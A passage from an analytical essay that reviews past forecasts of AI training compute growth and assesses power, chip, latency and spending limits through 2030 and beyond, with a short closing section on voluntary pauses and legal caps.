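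Carey called these dates upper bounds, and the trend broke long before them. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, and Carey thought a company could afford around two thousand times as much, so a lack of money can't explain the slowdown. More likely, nobody yet had a good reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

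The optimists did worse. Carey quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman telling a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. That would have meant a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2023. GPT-4, released that year, used about 2 × 10²⁵, a thousandth as much.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Neil Thompson and colleagues, concluded that limits on computing would "soon be constraining" for a range of applications, and would put important benchmark milestones out of reach if current trajectories held. "Soon" is too vague to score. In a magazine article the following year, the group estimated that halving the error of an image-recognition system took more than 500 times the compute, and that reducing the error on ImageNet, a standard test, to 5 percent would cost about $100 billion. The group also expected the limits to force researchers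 towards methods that need less compute, and this part of the prediction came true. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. But developers used the savings to train bigger models.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated Carey's exercise using the rental price of Google's AI chips. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and as much as the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027. They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest and suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend. Their forecast was correct,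 though by 2022 it was a safe one to make.

Their second limit was the supply of chips. They projected that by December 2025, training a single model would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The projection assumed that about 28 million Nvidia GPUs went to data centres each year, but the number reported for 2022 was 2.6 million. Even a tenfold error changes the date by only about a year, because the trend they used had training compute growing tenfold every eleven months.

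The third limit was communication, because chips must exchange results during training. Lohn and Musser called managing this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more processors. Their example of a large system had 4,480 GPUs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 in 2024, and OpenAI has since used a cluster of 100,000, so engineers have extended this limit a long way. Lohn and Musser mentioned electricity only in an endnote, as an environmental cost.

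### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Two years later, electricity was at the top of the list. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. The largest runs were growing fourfold a year, which would take them to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI thought a run of this size would probably be feasible.

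| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run this allows (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
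| Signal delay | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, of which ordinary computing would use 60. The company with the largest share of the other 30 might put 8 gigawatts into a single run. Because that is not much more than the 6 gigawatts needed, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on growth, followed by chips.

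Signal delay is a much looser limit. A model processes its training text in batches, and each batch must finish before the next starts. Within a batch, the model's layers also work in sequence, and the chips need at least about 120 microseconds per layer to calculate and exchange results. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on the recommended 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens, would need 233 million batches. Finishing in nine months would leave a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about 850 layers. That run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the trend projection for 2030.

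### The position in late 2026

Chip production has grown at close to the rate that Epoch AI's estimate required. Epoch AI had assumed that each year manufacturers would make 30 to 100 percent more chips and each chip would be 44 percent faster, so total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Analysts had expected Nvidia to ship at most that many H100s in all of 2024.

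Epoch AI also correctly expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not the processors themselves, to limit AI chip production. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that memory and packaging had limited AI chip production in 2025.

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million. If OpenAI's stock grew only as fast as world production, 2.5-fold a year, it would pass that number in under three years, ahead of the 2030 date. But OpenAI also needs chips for experiments and customers,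 so it could not use its whole stock for one run.

Serving customers already competes with training for chips. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its video generator Sora partly to free up compute, that Anthropic began metering use at peak hours, and that Google limited free access to Gemini 3. But this may not slow training much. Epoch AI assumed that 80 percent of a developer's compute would go to training. If the share fell to 50 percent, fourfold annual growth in compute would make up the difference in about four months.

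Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. AI investment is therefore close to what OpenAI gave in 2018 as the whole world's hardware budget, a figure it used to show how far away the limits on compute were.

The record is weakest on training compute itself, the quantity that all these forecasts concern. According to a mid-2026 summary of Epoch AI's main findings, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The summary still lists Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the compute behind GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos or Gemini 3, so nobody outside these companies can say whether compute for the largest run kept growing fivefold in 2026. Spending and chip sales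 suggest that it could have, but developers may have used the extra chips for experiments or to answer users.

### Delay or end?

A power shortage that takes five years to fix can be mistaken for a permanent limit. Power companies know how to build more capacity. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, and the United States added 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI calculated that paying for all the power equipment would add only about 40 percent to what a developer spends on chips in 2030. The delays are harder to shorten with money. In 2024, a new American plant waited about five years for a grid connection, a transformer could take two years to arrive, and transmission lines took about ten years.

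Some regions have also restricted data centres' use of the grid. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, and a 2025 Texas law requires large new ones to be ready to cut their power use in an emergency. Developers can avoid part of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

If such delays held up every site by two years, the largest training run in 2030 would be a sixteenth of the size projected from a trend of fourfold growth a year. Someone checking in 2030 might well conclude that growth had hit a limit, though it could continue at the old rate from the lower level.

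But the old rate can't continue for long even without delays. The power used by a training run would have to grow 2.4-fold a year to go from 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts in six years, while Epoch AI expected American data-centre capacity to grow by about 15 percent a year. Runs can grow that much faster than capacity only if AI uses a growing share of the power and a single run uses a growing share of AI's. If the 2.4-fold growth continued after 2030, by about 2035 one run would need as much electricity as the United States generated in 2023.

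OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grows fivefold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share will double every year, rising from a quarter to all of it in two years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips.

| Constraint | Whose limit | Alternatives | Incentive | Weakest assumption | Likely effect |
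| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Function | Working: on-site plants, linked sites | Strong | Practice: supply grows as utilities forecast | Delay, then slower growth |
| Chips and memory | Method | Working: new factories, rival chips | Strong | Practice: output at most doubles each year | Slower growth |
| Signal delay | Method | On paper: other network layouts | Strong | Practice: size of a batch | None before 2030 |
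| Budget | Function | None | Strong so far | Demand: revenue keeps up | End of fivefold growth |

By these markers, AI training will probably exceed the limits forecast for power and chips. Those limits depend on practices that industries can change, and people with a great deal of money want to change them. A forecast that compute will stop growing fivefold a year is much safer, because it doesn't depend on a limit at any particular level.

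### How long the money can last

A developer's spending has to grow by the growth in compute divided by the improvement in compute per dollar. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement at about 1.5-fold a year, which means that the price of a given amount of compute falls by a third. If compute grows fivefold, spending has to grow 5 / 1.5 = 3.3-fold. The number of years before it reaches a ceiling is

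years = ln(ceiling / starting level) / ln(5 / 1.5)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. This section uses that figure as its starting point and assumes that OpenAI's largest training run always takes the same share of its compute spending.

| Year | Compute (2026 = 1) | Spending |
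| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1 | $50 billion |
| 2027 | 5 | $167 billion |
| 2028 | 25 | $556 billion |
| 2029 | 125 | $1.9 trillion |
| 2030 | 625 | $6.2 trillion |
| 2031 | 3,125 | $21 trillion |
| 2032 | 15,625 | $69 trillion |

With a ceiling of $1 trillion a year, the trend lasts 2.5 years. It would last 3.3 years if the price of compute halved every year instead, and 1.9 years if the price stopped falling. Multiplying the ceiling by ten adds 1.9 years, so a rough estimate of the ceiling is enough. A developer could also extend the trend by putting more of its compute into one run. If the largest run now takes a tenth of the total, using all of it would add another 1.9 years, but the developer could do this only once.

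The leading developers are on roughly this path now. Epoch AI finds that compute spending has been growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They can't pay for this out of revenue alone. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, based on press reports, puts Anthropic's training costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion, almost as much as its revenue of $4.5 billion, and serving its customers took another $2.7 billion of compute. Investors covered the difference. They could cover a gap ten times as large, but the table shows a single company's compute spending in 2029 at more than twice the annual sales of Amazon or Walmart.

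This resembles the supersonic airliner, where physics allowed faster travel than customers would pay for. But airlines never had to ration seats on Concorde, whereas AI companies are turning paying customers away. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that AI able to replace most human labour would justify investing trillions of dollars, since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. That would greatly raise the limit on spending, but spending in the table passes $60 trillion in 2032. For the trend to continue after that, the world economy would have to grow about threefold a year.

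Ordering too much compute is also risky. Tech Brew reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said losing customers for a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. A developer that takes this view will slow its spending well before it reaches its borrowing limit.

If spending levelled off, the compute used in the largest training run would still grow as compute got cheaper, but it would double about every 20 months instead of every five. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) found about the same 20-month doubling before the deep-learning era. If the predicted plateau in GPU speed arrives, it would slow growth further, though better algorithms would make up for some of the loss. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) thought private companies could reach about a million times GPT-4's effective compute without government money, a figure that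 counts algorithmic progress as well as chips.

### Decisions to stop

A developer can also stop a training run because it doubts that it can control the resulting model, and a government can forbid one. The four markers cover neither case, since they concern what engineers can do and what buyers will pay for. A pause by one company delays its growth. If compute grows fivefold a year, six months without progress leaves the company's largest run 2.2 times smaller than it would have been, and its rivals can carry on.

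A legal cap on training compute could hold as long as governments enforced it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks and puts extra duties on their developers, but it does not limit how much compute they can use. Grok 4 was trained with about 50 times the Act's threshold. Whether governments ever set a cap, and at what level, depends on politics and on how AI systems behave, so figures for chips, power or revenue would not help forecasters predict it.
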